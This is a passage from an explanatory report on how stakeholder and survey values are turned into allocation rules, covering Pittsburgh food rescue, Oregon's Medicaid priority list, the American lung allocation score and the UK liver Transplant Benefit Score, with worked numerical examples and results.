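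412 Food Rescue's dispatchers now use a simpler tool called Suggested Nonprofits, which the software platform Food Rescue Hero introduced in 2024. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* traces the tool to a research partnership with Min Kyung Lee, who led the voting project. The tool removes organisations that are closed or can't take the food, then ranks the rest, favouring those that are nearby or haven't received a donation for a while. The published descriptions don't mention personal models or votes. Food Rescue Hero wanted to include food insecurity, but left it out because the data doesn't cover all the areas it serves.

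The staff's own models had weighted distance and time since the last donation most heavily. Donors, recipients and volunteers had given income, poverty and food access about as much weight as those two factors, but none of the three affects the ranking today because of missing data. The result is close to what the staff might have chosen alone, though nobody decided to overrule the other groups.

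In *People Over Algorithms*, Ridge reports that the number of donations to the least-served quarter of Food Rescue Hero's sites has doubled since the launch. This is encouraging, but there was no comparison group, and donations to these sites had little room to fall. Ridge also insists that people should keep the final say, because a dispatcher may know that a shelter is unusually full on a rainy day.

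Researchers have reused the Pittsburgh data more than the method. To test new theory, *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) uses the models of 18 participants, and *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses the answers of 19. No later allocation project appears to have let stakeholders' models vote on real decisions. *Automating Food Drop* (2024) describes a matching system that a partner organisation uses, but the researchers chose its algorithm through mathematical proofs and experiments. Stanford's *Researchers tap data science to aid volunteering nonprofits* (2026) reports that a similar redesign for Feeding America, a food bank network, sent more donations to smaller food banks and reduced waste.

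## Oregon's list of treatments: public survey values in a funding formula

Almost thirty years before the Pittsburgh project, Oregon tried to use surveyed public values to decide which treatments Medicaid would fund. American states run Medicaid, a health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and the federal government helps to pay for it. About 400,000 Oregonians had no health insurance in 1991, according to the Oregon Health Services Commission's *Prioritization of Health Services* (1991). A 1989 law set out to open Medicaid to everyone below the federal poverty line, an estimated 118,200 more people, and to pay for this by covering fewer treatments.

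The law created a commission of five doctors, a nurse, a social worker and four consumers to rank treatments from most to least important. The legislature would set the budget, and Medicaid would cover treatments as far down the list as the budget allowed. If money later ran short, the state had to drop treatments from the bottom of the list. It could not remove people from the programme or pay doctors less.

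### The formula and the telephone survey

Each entry on the list paired a condition with a treatment, such as appendicitis with surgery. The commission's first method ranked the pairs by this ratio, with the lowest figure at the top:

cost of treatment / (years of benefit × gain in quality of life)

Doctors estimated what would happen to an average patient within five years, with and without the treatment. The value of each outcome came from a 1990 telephone survey in which 1,001 Oregonians rated about 30 health situations from 0 (as bad as death) to 100 (good health). Just as many people refused to take part. The commission turned the ratings into weights that show how much each problem lowers a person's quality of life on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (perfect health). It had adapted the survey from a scale by Robert Kaplan, a California researcher, whose own weights were sometimes very different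 from Oregon's.

| Problem | Oregon's weight | Kaplan's weight |
|---|---|---|
| In bed, or in a wheelchair that someone else controls | 0.560 | 0.077 |
| Trouble with alcohol or drugs | 0.455 | not included |
| Wheelchair or walker under one's own control | 0.373 | 0.060 |
| Coughing, wheezing or trouble breathing | 0.318 | 0.257 |
| Pain or weakness in the back or joints | 0.253 | 0.299 |
| Seizures, blackouts or coma | 0.114 | 0.407 |
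| Glasses or contact lenses | 0.055 | 0.011 |

The commission's own worked example is a heart attack. Subtracting the weight for a problem from 1 gives the value of living with it.

| Outcome after five years | Value | With treatment | Without treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0 | 10% | 30% |
| Chest pain | 0.747 | 30% | 30% |
| Shortness of breath | 0.682 | 30% | 20% |
| Return to former health | 1 | 30% | 20% |

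Multiplying each value by its probability and adding the results gives an average of 0.7287 with treatment and 0.5605 without, a gain of 0.1682. The typical patient is 46, and the commission assumed the benefit lasts 29 years, until age 75. Treatment costs $32,500, so the ratio is 32,500 / (29 × 0.1682), or about $6,663 per quality-adjusted life year.

### A capped tooth and an inflamed appendix

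Baron and Ubel (2001) recount in *Revising a priority list based on cost-effectiveness* that the first list, produced in 1990, ranked surgery for appendicitis and for ectopic pregnancy, both of which can kill, about level with dental caps for exposed teeth. Some invented figures show how the caps could even rank above the surgery.

| | Cost | Gain in quality of life | Years of benefit | Cost per quality-adjusted year |
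|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capping a tooth | $50 | 0.1 | 5 | $100 |
| Removing an appendix | $6,000 | 0.9 | 50 | $133 |

The appendix operation gives each patient 90 times as many quality-adjusted years as capping a tooth (45 against 0.5), but it costs 120 times as much. For the price of one operation, the state could cap 120 teeth and gain 60 quality-adjusted years instead of 45. The formula therefore ranks tooth capping above the operation, although few people would let someone die of appendicitis to pay for capping teeth.

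The commission found such rankings counterintuitive and never sent the list to the legislature.

### Categories and adjustment by hand

For its second attempt, the commission sorted treatments into 17 categories and ranked the categories. Each commissioner scored every category from 1 to 10 on three criteria: its value to society, its value to a person who needs it, and how essential it was to basic care. Each commissioner also decided how much each criterion should count. Infertility treatment, for instance, might get 10 for value to the individual, 2 for value to society and 1 for being essential to basic care. The commissioners compared scores, argued about large differences and could revise their own scores before the staff averaged them.

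The first category was treatments that prevent death and bring full recovery, such as appendix surgery. Maternity care was second, fillings for decayed teeth were in the tenth category, and treatments with little or no effect on quality of life came last. Within each category, the commission ranked treatments by their gain in quality of life, still calculated with the survey weights but without cost or duration. The commissioners then moved entries that looked out of place, taking into account cost, how common a condition was and whether early treatment could prevent something worse. The list that went to the legislature in 1991 had 709 entries.

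Public values now influenced the list mainly through the commissioners' interpretation of 47 community meetings. The meetings had produced 13 shared values, such as prevention, equity and quality of life, but had not ranked them. The Oregon Health Services Commission calculated that a treatment's position on the final list had a correlation of only 0.10 with the original cost ratio, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The correlation with the gain in quality of life was much stronger, at 0.47 ignoring the sign. But this doesn't prove that the survey shaped the list, because the commissioners had put life-saving categories near the top anyway. *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences*, an appendix to a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, concluded that the gain in quality of life did not do much to determine the order.

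### Why the first list failed

Some of the trouble was bad data. Medicaid's records didn't show the cost of treating each condition. If a patient being treated for depression also got a cream for poison oak, the cream counted as a cost of depression. The survey weights were rough too. The weight for chest pain in the heart attack example comes from a question about painful backs and joints. Comas counted for less than trouble sleeping (0.114 against 0.248), and the commission suggested that people may have been thinking of fainting. The question also described a patient who was already confined to a bed or wheelchair in hospital and needed help to eat, so many people may have had few points left to take away for the blackouts.

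Errors of this size matter most for cheap treatments. If the gain from capping a tooth in the example above were 0.05 instead of 0.1, the cost per quality-adjusted year would double to $200 and appendectomy would rank above it. People seem to exaggerate minor problems on such scales. Baron and Ubel cite a study in which people rated life with a harmless hand cyst that hurts mildly about once a month at 92 out of 100. Taken literally, that rating implies that curing 13 people of such cysts would do more good than saving one person from death for the same number of years.

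Tengs, Meyer and colleagues (1996), in *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness*, compared Oregon's lists with published estimates of cost-effectiveness. The correlation was −0.08 for the 1990 list, 0.39 for the 1991 list, and about 0.25 for the 1992 and 1993 lists. The 1990 list was meant to follow cost-effectiveness but had almost no relation to it, and the commissioners came closer after they abandoned the cost-effectiveness ratio. The 1990 list was therefore a poor test of whether the public would accept a ranking by cost-effectiveness.

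The formula itself also had faults. It left out the cost of not treating someone, for which the commission could find no reliable figures, so it did not count the savings from treatments that prevented expensive illnesses. When subcommittees tried the formula with this cost, without it, and with no costs at all, the three rankings did not resemble one another.

A deeper fault may be that the survey asked people how bad a condition would be, and the commission used the answers to decide whom to treat. Baron and Ubel describe someone who rates a condition as halfway between death and normal health. That rating implies that curing 100 people of it is worth as much as saving 50 lives, yet the same person might prefer saving 25 lives to curing the 100. Some researchers would therefore ask people directly how many cures are worth one life, a method called the person trade-off. The commission acknowledged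 that Oregon's survey did not require people to make trade-offs.

David Hadorn, a doctor who had advised the commission, argued in 1991 that better data would not have fixed the list. Baron and Ubel summarise his view as being that the formula ignored the "rule of rescue", people's wish to give priority to patients whose lives are in danger. The patient with appendicitis is an identifiable person who will die without help, while the 120 people with bad teeth each lose a little. A formula that only adds up benefits does not account for a special duty to the first patient. The person trade-off might capture some of this duty, since it lets people give extra weight to saving a life.

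Baron and Ubel suspected that objections to the list also came from a mistake in reasoning. They asked 70 people to rate 16 treatments, taking the price of each into account, then showed each person a priority list based on their own answers. Two-thirds wanted to change the list, and they tended to move expensive treatments up. The tendency was weak (an average correlation of 0.11), but faulty cost records or other people's values can't explain it. Baron and Ubel suggest that people looking at a finished list notice how much a treatment does for one patient and forget how many others the same money could help. In a second experiment, with 66 people, participants wanted fewer changes if they had first considered whether each treatment did more or less than half as much good as preventing death.

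Bad data is the explanation with the most direct evidence, but that evidence doesn't rule out Hadorn's. The commissioners put saving lives first as soon as they were free to, and Baron and Ubel's experiments measured only part of the wish to revise the list. If people do overlook cost when they read a list, that is a reason to distrust some of their objections, but it doesn't show that everyone who would save the appendicitis patient is mistaken.

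### The disability objection

Oregon needed a waiver from federal Medicaid rules to use its list. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) refused in August 1992. HHS's *Rejection of Oregon's Comprehensive Waiver* (1992) said this was mainly because the plan would discriminate against disabled people and so violate the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990. Part of the objection was to the telephone survey, in which respondents, most of whom had no serious disability, rated what life with one would be like.

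Suppose two treatments each cost $30,000 and save a patient from certain death for 30 years, but one patient recovers fully and the other will use a wheelchair. Under the original formula, the cost per quality-adjusted year is $1,000 for the first patient and $1,595 for the second, because each year of the second patient's life counts for 37% less. With Kaplan's weight for wheelchair use, the second figure would be $1,064. Because the formula adds a person's weights together, some lives have a negative value. A person who is confined to bed (0.560) and has trouble with alcohol (0.455) has a value of −0.015, so saving that person's life would count as a harm.

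People with experience of a condition may also judge it less harshly. The commission found this for five of the problems in its survey, including trouble learning or remembering and trouble breathing. It reported no such difference for wheelchair use, but a general sample of 1,001 people may have included too few wheelchair users to show one.

Surveying only disabled people would not entirely remove the difficulty. If they rated life in a wheelchair as highly as any other life, the formula would treat both patients equally, but it would assign no value to restoring someone's ability to walk. The formula uses one number for both the value of a cure and the value of a life, even though someone can reasonably think that walking matters without thinking that people who can't walk matter less.

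By 1992 the survey weights had limited influence on the list, which weakens this part of the federal case. But the categories raised the same problem without any survey. Treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery ranked first, while those that prevent death without full recovery ranked third. The law exempted people who qualified for Medicaid because they were aged, blind or disabled, so they kept their existing benefits. Other patients who had a disability, or whose illness left them with one, had no such protection.

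Oregon revised its application and received the waiver in March 1993, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritized List Overview*.

### What defenders claimed, and what became of the list

Kitzhaber, the plan's chief architect, argued in *Prioritising health services in an era of limits* that the priorities rested on a broad consensus and that public involvement had brought social values into the list. *The Oregon Plan*, an Australian assessment written before the scheme began, reported much praise for the plan's openness. More than 1,500 people attended the commission's 12 public hearings, where speakers pressed for dental care, prevention, mental health care and addiction treatment. The commission recommended adding mental health care and addiction treatment to the main list.

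The plan also extended Medicaid to more poor people, and if the legislature wanted to save money, it had to name the treatments it would stop covering. However, families already on Medicaid could lose treatments ranked below the funding line so that other poor people could have insurance, while better-off Oregonians gave up nothing.

Oregon still has the list, but since 2008 its method has ranked nine broad categories and put more emphasis on prevention and chronic disease (Oregon Health Authority, *Prioritization Methodology*, 2013). The funding line has not moved since 2012, because the federal government stopped allowing changes that would reduce benefits (Oregon Health Authority, *Benefit Update Project Frequently Asked Questions*, 2024). Oregon can therefore no longer cover fewer treatments in order to cover more people, which was the purpose of the list.

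Oregon is due to remove the funding line by 1 January 2027, under terms it agreed with the federal government in 2022. The list now has 641 lines, 470 of them funded. Under the draft plan in the Oregon Health Authority's *Notice of Intent* (2026), it will remain as guidance on which treatments are medically necessary, but a treatment's rank will no longer be a reason to refuse it. The state expects the additional treatments to raise its payments to Medicaid health plans by only 0.7%. Those plans have campaigned to keep the list, and COHO's *Work Group Mounts Effort to Save Oregon's Prioritized List* (2025) reports complaints that officials had not properly projected the effects of the change. A bill on the transition failed in the 2026 legislative session.

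England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) still uses survey-based quality weights when it decides whether a new treatment is worth its cost to the National Health Service. *Blindly applying cost effectiveness to coverage decisions is dumb*, a blog post on health economics, notes that NICE considers fairness and other ethical factors alongside the resulting figure, as Oregon's commission did.

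## Lungs in the United States: a score weighted by a community exercise

In March 2023, OPTN replaced categories with a composite score in the American rules for donated lungs, the first organ for which it did so. Oregon's commissioners had made the opposite change, from a formula to ranked categories. OPTN sets the rules for organs from people who have died and also runs the kidney exchange with the published points table.

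### From 36 categories to one score

Under the old rules, a computer sorted patients into 36 categories by age, blood type and the distance between their hospital and the donor's. It considered medical priority only within each category. *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy* (Stewart, Wood and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of two adults with the same blood type as the donor. Patient A is 200 nautical miles away and has a medical priority of 50 on a scale of 0 to 100, while Patient B is 251 nautical miles away and has a priority of 90. The old rules offered the lungs to Patient A first, because the nearest zone ended at 250 nautical miles (about 460 km).

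The new rule gives every patient a score out of 100 each time lungs become available. Miller and Alcorn (2021) explained its parts to OPTN's board in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*.

| Part | What earns points | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | A high risk of dying within a year without a transplant | 25% |
| Survival after transplant | Long expected survival over the following five years | 25% |
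| Candidate biology | A blood type, antibodies or a height that make suitable donors rare (5% each) | 15% |
| Patient access | Being under 18 (20%) or having once donated an organ (5%) | 25% |
| Placement efficiency | Being near the donor, which saves travel costs (5%) and time and trouble (5%) | 10% |

For each attribute, a rating scale converts the patient's facts into a number from 0 to 100, which is multiplied by the attribute's weight. Urgency has a weight of 25%, so a patient who rates 75.608 for urgency gets 18.902 points.

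The shapes of the scales involve moral judgements too. Every extra day of expected survival after a transplant earns the same number of points, but the urgency scale gets steeper as death approaches. Miller and Alcorn reason that someone with four days to live loses a quarter of their remaining chances when a day passes, while someone with 100 days loses only 1%.

### The weights hidden in the old rules

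Before setting new weights, OPTN wanted to know what weights the old rules implied. Stewart and colleagues used revealed preference analysis, which usually infers people's priorities from their choices. They applied it to 6,466 lists, each ranking about 400 patients, that a computer program had produced for adult donors in 2018.

They used rank-ordered logistic regression, which extends the idea of the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to whole lists. It treats a list as a series of choices, in which the program picks the first patient from everybody, the second from those who remain, and so on. For adult patients, the best-fitting weights gave this formula:

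score = 0.040 × medical priority − 0.007 × distance + 1.008 for an identical blood type (or − 1.008 for one that is merely compatible)

Patient A scores 2.000 − 1.400 + 1.008 = 1.608 and Patient B scores 3.600 − 1.757 + 1.008 = 2.851. The formula therefore ranks Patient B first, although it was derived from rules that ranked Patient A first. Under those rules, distance determined the order of patients in different zones but had no effect on the order within a zone, and the formula averages these two effects. Its rankings were otherwise close to those under the old rules, with an average correlation of 0.93.

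To compare the attributes, the researchers multiplied each weight by the full range of its attribute. Distance then accounted for 81% of the old policy, medical priority for 10%, blood type for 5% and age for 4%. These percentages depend on the ranges used. The 81% assumes a range of 4,415 nautical miles, which is farther than lungs normally travel. With a range of 1,000 nautical miles, the same formula gives distance about 48%.

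### Turning stated ratios into weights

The other source of weights was the analytic hierarchy process, in which people rate how much more important one attribute is than another, from 1 (equal) to 9 (extremely more important). For example, someone might rate urgency as twice as important as survival and six times as important as closeness to the donor, and survival as three times as important as closeness.

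| | Urgency | Survival | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Survival | 1/2 | 1 | 3 |
| Closeness | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1 |

Dividing each number by its column's total gives 0.6 for urgency, 0.3 for survival and 0.1 for closeness in all three columns, so these are the weights. They can then be used to score two patients whose attributes are already rated from 0 to 100.

| | Urgency (0.6) | Survival (0.3) | Closeness (0.1) | Score |
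|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 90 | 50 | 20 | 71 |
| Finn | 60 | 70 | 100 | 67 |

If the person gives the same first and last answers as before but calls urgency and closeness equally important, the answers contradict one another, because the first and last together imply that urgency is six times as important as closeness (2 × 3). The columns now give different weights: 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 in the first, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the second, and 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 in the third. Their averages are about 0.40, 0.37 and 0.23, which give Finn a score of 73 and Eva 59.

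Thomas Saaty, who devised the method, measured such contradictions with a consistency ratio, which compares them with those in random answers. The ratio is 0 for the first set of answers and about 0.3 for the second, well above his usual limit of 0.1. The ratio shows that the answers conflict, but not which ones the person would want to change.

### Who took part, and what they wanted

In *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise*, Alcorn (2020) reports the answers of 196 people, who compared six attributes in pairs and took eight minutes on average. According to a meeting summary by OPTN (2020), 44% worked in transplant hospitals, and 31% were patients, a group that included relatives and donors. Another 9% worked for organ procurement organisations, which recover organs in their region and offer them to hospitals, while 4% came from tissue-matching laboratories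 and 5% from the general public. Many of the patients lived around Washington, D.C., because a committee member there had encouraged them to take part.

The groups disagreed in ways that reflect their work. Only hospital staff ranked urgency first. Procurement staff ranked people who had once donated an organ first, while every other group ranked them last or second to last. When the calculation included only urgency and survival, the general public gave survival 64% of the weight and hospital staff gave it 44%. Survival had 33% of the weight in the old medical priority score.

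Alcorn's main comparison gives all six groups equal weight, so about eight laboratory staff had as much influence as 86 hospital staff. In Pittsburgh, the participants themselves proposed how to divide the votes among the groups.

| Attribute | Old policy, as inferred | Community | Score adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 7% | 18% | 25% |
| Survival after transplant | 3% | 19% | 25% |
| Age | 4% | 22% | 20% |
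| Candidate biology | 5% | 18% | 15% |
| Past organ donation | none | 11% | 5% |
| Closeness or placement efficiency | 81% | 10% | 10% |

Participants in the kidney surveys chose between two described patients, but in this exercise people compared attributes in the abstract. OPTN's lung committee, made up of doctors, patients and others, had trouble with this when its members did the exercise themselves. OPTN (2020) reports that some members tried to weight urgency and survival equally, but the results favoured urgency by 2.2 to 1 because the method calculates the weights from all the answers together. The results also gave placement efficiency only 6% of the weight, and one member doubted that the committee wanted that. Another said that people don't think of an increase from 1,700 to 2,000 miles in the same way as an increase from 50 to 350.

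### Where the committee departed from the community

The committee accepted the community's view that urgency and survival should count equally, but gave each more weight, at 25% of the score. Miller and Alcorn say that the community wanted about a quarter for each, although Alcorn's own report gives 18% and 19%. Their stronger argument is that, of the options simulated, 25% for each saved the most lives before and after surgery combined. Participants had weighed only one-year survival, but the committee switched to five-year survival because some of them commented that one year was too short.

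The committee made its largest cut to the weight for past organ donors. It reasoned that these donors very rarely need lungs, that a larger share would take weight from other factors, and that the urgency score would reflect any harm the donation had done. For biology, simulations suggested that a weight of about 5% for blood type would do most to even out patients' chances. For children, weights above 20% brought little further improvement.

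The committee kept the community's 10% weight for placement efficiency after comparing it with higher weights. These are the simulated results when urgency and survival are weighted equally.

| | Old policy | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths on the waiting list | 435 | 260 | 269 | 280 |
| Median distance (nautical miles) | 195 | 353 | 283 | 236 |
| Lungs likely to need a flight | 81% | 79% | 73% | 69% |

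The exercise therefore served as advice to the committee. It moved the committee towards putting less weight on distance and equal weights on urgency and survival, but the committee set most of the exact numbers using simulations and its own judgement.

### Results since 2023

OPTN introduced the score on 9 March 2023. The figures below come from monitoring reports by OPTN (2023) and OPTN (2024) and, for distance, from OPTN's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants*. A patient-year is one patient waiting for one year.

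| | Before | After | Period compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplants | 1,387 | 1,543 | Six months |
| Transplants per 100 patient-years | 281 | 327 | One year |
| Deaths or removals as too sick, per 100 patient-years | 24 | 17 | One year |
| Median distance (nautical miles) | 193 | 344 | Three months |

*Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, a review of the early studies, finds no loss of short-term survival, even though longer journeys could have damaged the lungs. HealthDay reports a study in which women's transplant rate, adjusted for other differences, rose from 0.68 to 0.84 times men's. Points for height may have helped, since short patients have fewer suitable donors.

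These are comparisons over time, and SRTR, the national registry of transplant recipients, also reports a large increase in donors, which would have raised transplants and reduced deaths under almost any rule. The score probably helped too, since the simulations had predicted fewer deaths, but the reports can't separate its effect from that of the extra donors.

### The blood-type mistake

As with kidneys, type O patients depend on type O donors, whose organs other patients can also use. The old system protected type O patients by ranking patients with the donor's blood type ahead of those with a compatible type within each zone. The new score replaced this protection with a few points, and in the first three months transplants for type O patients fell from 308 to 276, even as the total rose.

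The simulations had not predicted this. OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase After Modified Blood Type Rating Scale* explains that they had not screened out donors with incompatible blood types. Simulated type O patients could therefore receive incompatible lungs, which made their prospects look better than they were. OPTN found the error in July 2023 and changed the blood-type points on 27 September, after which transplants for type O patients increased.

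The correction closed only part of the gap between type O patients and those with other blood types. In October 2025 the committee compared two years under the corrected score with the two years before the reform (OPTN, 2025). Type O patients were getting transplants faster and dying less often on the list, but patients with other blood types had gained more transplants, so the gap was wider than before the reform. The result could count as a success if the priority is total benefit, or a failure if it is equal chances.

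Type O patients already had the maximum of five points. When the committee simulated giving blood type more weight, the gap narrowed, and total deaths and travel distance changed little. The committee decided to propose new blood-type priorities to the board.

### Offers out of order

By then another problem had taken priority. A score only ranks patients. Staff at a procurement organisation still have to offer the lungs to one hospital after another, and if they skip patients, OPTN calls it allocation out of sequence. In October 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, reported that in preliminary analyses a rise in such allocations correlated with the introduction of the score. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* describes the finding but does not give the size of the rise.

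HRSA says this is because the new lists are harder to work through. The old lists used distance to group patients at nearby hospitals at the top, but the new score mixes patients from many places. OPTN (2025), a summary of a 30 October meeting, reports that the median number of hospitals among the first 25 patients rose from about 8 to 15. A procurement representative told the committee that reaching the twentieth patient could take more than 11 hours, because hospitals have at least half an hour to answer each offer. HRSA's data also showed more skipping on lists with more hospitals near the top.

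The committee was not convinced. Most skipping happened early in the list, before staff would have had to call many hospitals, and a few procurement organisations accounted for most of it. One organisation's representative said it had placed only five sets of lungs out of sequence that year. In four cases the donor's family or hospital had set a time limit, and in the fifth a hospital had backed out late. An HRSA representative replied that staff might have learned to skip patients, going straight to a hospital likely to accept because they expect many refusals. The information on why staff skip patients might settle the matter, but HRSA itself called it poor.

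Two further points complicate HRSA's account. Halpern, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Out of Sequence in Lung Transplant*, found that skipping tended to send medically complex lungs to less urgent patients, and HRSA cited their work as showing that such lungs also travelled farther. If staff mainly wanted to avoid long trips, the lungs should have gone to nearer hospitals. But several hospitals may already have refused these lungs, in which case sending them far away could be better than not using them. Skipping is also more common for some organs that have no such score, according to Thomas Kaleekal, a doctor who commented on the proposal, so the score cannot be the only cause.

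### Changing the weights in response

On 20 November 2025, OPTN's board voted to raise the weight of placement efficiency from 10% to 15% and reduce the other weights proportionally. Urgency and survival each fell from 25% to 23.6%. Blood type fell from 5% to 4.7%, a month after the committee had set out to help type O patients. The board used an emergency procedure, so the change was already in force when OPTN invited public comments on it in May 2026. OPTN expects shorter journeys and better compliance but acknowledges that some skipping will continue.

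The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), a patient group, objects that the board overrode the unanimous advice of its lung committee and that the problem had largely resolved itself. The committee had opposed any change expected to raise deaths on the waiting list. It wanted OPTN to deal with the organisations that skipped patients most often and to let staff offer lungs to several hospitals at once. Neeraj Sinha, another commenter, argued that the board was giving up fairness to fix an operational problem. A Cleveland Clinic study reported by RT Magazine suggests that giving more weight to closeness may most affect patients with few compatible donors. Kaleekal supports the change because he considers any skipping fundamentally unfair to the patients on the list.

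In the 2021 simulations, moving from 10% to 15% cut the median distance by 70 nautical miles and added nine deaths, though there were still far fewer deaths than under the old policy. These figures are only a rough guide, because the simulated version took the five points only from urgency and survival. Nobody has shown how much the change will reduce skipping. If it reduces it very little, patients will have been harmed in exchange for shorter trips, which the community exercise ranked low.

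Skipping the list also overrides the values in the score without anyone voting to change them. An analysis presented to the committee found that 87% of type O donors' lungs went to type O patients when staff followed the list, but only 78% when they didn't. Two years of consultation over a few percentage points have little effect when staff ignore the ranking. Skipping by a few organisations also helped lead the board to change the weights for everyone. Stricter enforcement would avoid that, but it could waste lungs if staff really do run out of time. Designers would do better to test how long staff need to carry out a ranking before adopting it, much as they simulate deaths and distances.

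### Kidneys and other organs

OPTN intended to give every organ a score of this kind. In 2023 it was developing scores for kidneys, livers and pancreases, and was about to publish a first paper on hearts. HRSA has since paused the work. In *HRSA Feedback Regarding Potential Implications of Analytic Choices for OPTN AOOS Datasets* (Lynch, 2025), the head of its transplant branch explains that this is mainly because OPTN has limited money and more urgent problems, including skipped patients and the safety of organ donation.

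Lynch expects the work to resume when resources allow, but he set no date. OPTN must first submit a plan to reduce skipping for lungs, and another to monitor and limit it for the next organ to get a score, which he suggests could be the heart.

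## Livers in the United Kingdom: a score that maximises predicted benefit

The American lung score gives separate points for urgency and for survival after surgery, so people had to decide how much each should count. The Transplant Benefit Score, which NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) introduced for livers in March 2018, avoids that decision. It predicts how long each patient would live with and without a particular liver, and the patient with the largest difference comes first. NHSBT decided in advance that the aim was to gain the most life, and used data only to learn how to make the predictions.

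### Need, utility or benefit

Before 2018, each liver went first to the local transplant centre, where doctors usually gave it to their sickest suitable patient. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) explains that a working group began to look for a national rule in 2013. NHSBT asked it for the rule with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it. The group compared three principles:

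- need, which favours the patient who would die soonest without a transplant
- utility, which favours the patient who would live longest after one
- benefit, which favours the patient with the largest difference between the two

The British Liver Trust, a charity, sets out the arguments for and against each. Allocating by need keeps deaths on the list low, and doctors can predict who is likely to die without a transplant, but the sickest patients may not live as long afterwards. Allocating by utility gets the most use from each liver, but more of the sickest patients die, and survival after a transplant is hard to predict. Allocating by benefit is meant to balance the two, but benefit is the hardest to measure. The working group recommended benefit in 2014, and NHSBT's liver committee approved it in principle in May 2015, after asking patient groups and others for comments.

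### Two predictions and a subtraction

NHS Blood and Transplant's *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, a set of slides for hospital staff, describes how the score works. Statisticians built one model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant. Each has one version for patients with hepatocellular carcinoma, a type of liver cancer, and one for everybody else. They fitted the waiting-list versions to data from 660 cancer patients and 3,859 others, and the post-transplant versions to data from 430 and 2,495. The original score used 21 facts about the patient, such as age, blood tests and tumour size, and 7 about the donor, while the current one uses 16 and 6.

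Each model produces a survival curve, which shows the share of similar patients who would still be alive at each point in time. The area under the curve over five years is the average time they would live within that period. The score is the area with a transplant minus the area without one, in days, so it depends on when people would die. If a transplant would keep two patients alive beyond five years, the one who would otherwise die next month scores higher than the one who would otherwise die in four years. The British Liver Trust's simpler description of the score, as the difference in a person's chances of being alive in five years, leaves out this timing.

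The score doesn't decide every case. Children have priority through other lists, as do patients whose livers have suddenly failed. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, about half of the total, go to the nearest centre, and its doctors choose the patient. A random draw sends 10% of the livers that reach the ordinary adult list to patients with less common conditions, who receive them in order of waiting time.

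### A 30-year-old and a 60-year-old

Suppose one liver suits both Gwen, who is 30, and Hugh, who is 60. This table gives invented percentages of patients like them who would still be alive after each year.

| | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average years lived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gwen, no transplant | 100 | 80 | 64 | 50 | 40 | 32 | 3.0 |
| Gwen, transplant | 100 | 92 | 90 | 88 | 87 | 86 | 4.5 |
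| Hugh, no transplant | 100 | 36 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Hugh, transplant | 100 | 91 | 88 | 86 | 84 | 82 | 4.4 |

The last column averages the percentages at the start and end of each year and adds up the five results. Over the five years, the transplant would give Gwen 1.5 extra years of life and Hugh 3.4. Their scores are about 550 and 1,240, so Hugh gets the liver.

Gwen would still gain more life in total. Most of her extra years would come after the fifth, so they aren't included in the score, while Hugh would probably die well within the five years without a transplant. If we extend the invented curves, their order depends on how many years the score covers.

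| Years counted | Gwen's gain | Hugh's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 7.0 |
| 25 | 14.3 | 12.4 |
| Whole life | 25.6 | 13.0 |

Counting ten years instead of five would still put Hugh first. A modest extension might therefore do little for younger patients.

Real scores follow a similar pattern. Researchers examined the records of 2,093 people with chronic liver disease whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh assessed from 2002 onwards. Of these, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough for the waiting list. The researchers combined the records with synthetic data to model each person's score. The table gives medians, so the rows don't subtract exactly.

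| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UKELD, the older British score) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival after a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The older patients scored almost twice as high although their disease was no more severe. Some older patients could score high enough to make an offer likely while they were still too well to qualify for the waiting list, whereas many younger patients needed very severe disease to score that high. The American and Eurotransplant scores did not favour either age group.

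Nearly all of the gap comes from predicted survival without a transplant. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that about 85% of patients survive for five years after a transplant, so the model predicts about four and a half years of survival, out of a possible five, for almost everybody. The score subtracts predicted survival without a transplant from that nearly constant figure, so it ranks patients mainly by need, which was one of the principles the working group had passed over.

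### The simulations behind the scheme

The simulations that NHSBT used to justify the score had already suggested that it would improve little on allocating livers by need. Statisticians estimated what would have happened under each rule, using the 1,287 patients who joined the list in 2013 and that year's 629 donors.

| | Died or became too ill for a transplant | Patient-years lived |
|---|---|---|
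| Actual allocation | 93 | 4,581 |
| Need | 48 | 5,187 |
| Utility | 95 | 4,779 |
| Benefit | 48 | 5,262 |

The benefit rule performed best and, according to the slides, could save 45 more lives a year on the waiting list than the existing arrangements. The need rule saved the same number and added 606 patient-years, 89% of the 681 that the benefit rule added. Some of that improvement probably came from offering livers nationally, which all three new rules did. The figures also depend on estimates, since nobody can observe how patients would have fared with livers that went to other people.

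### Deaths and waiting times since 2018

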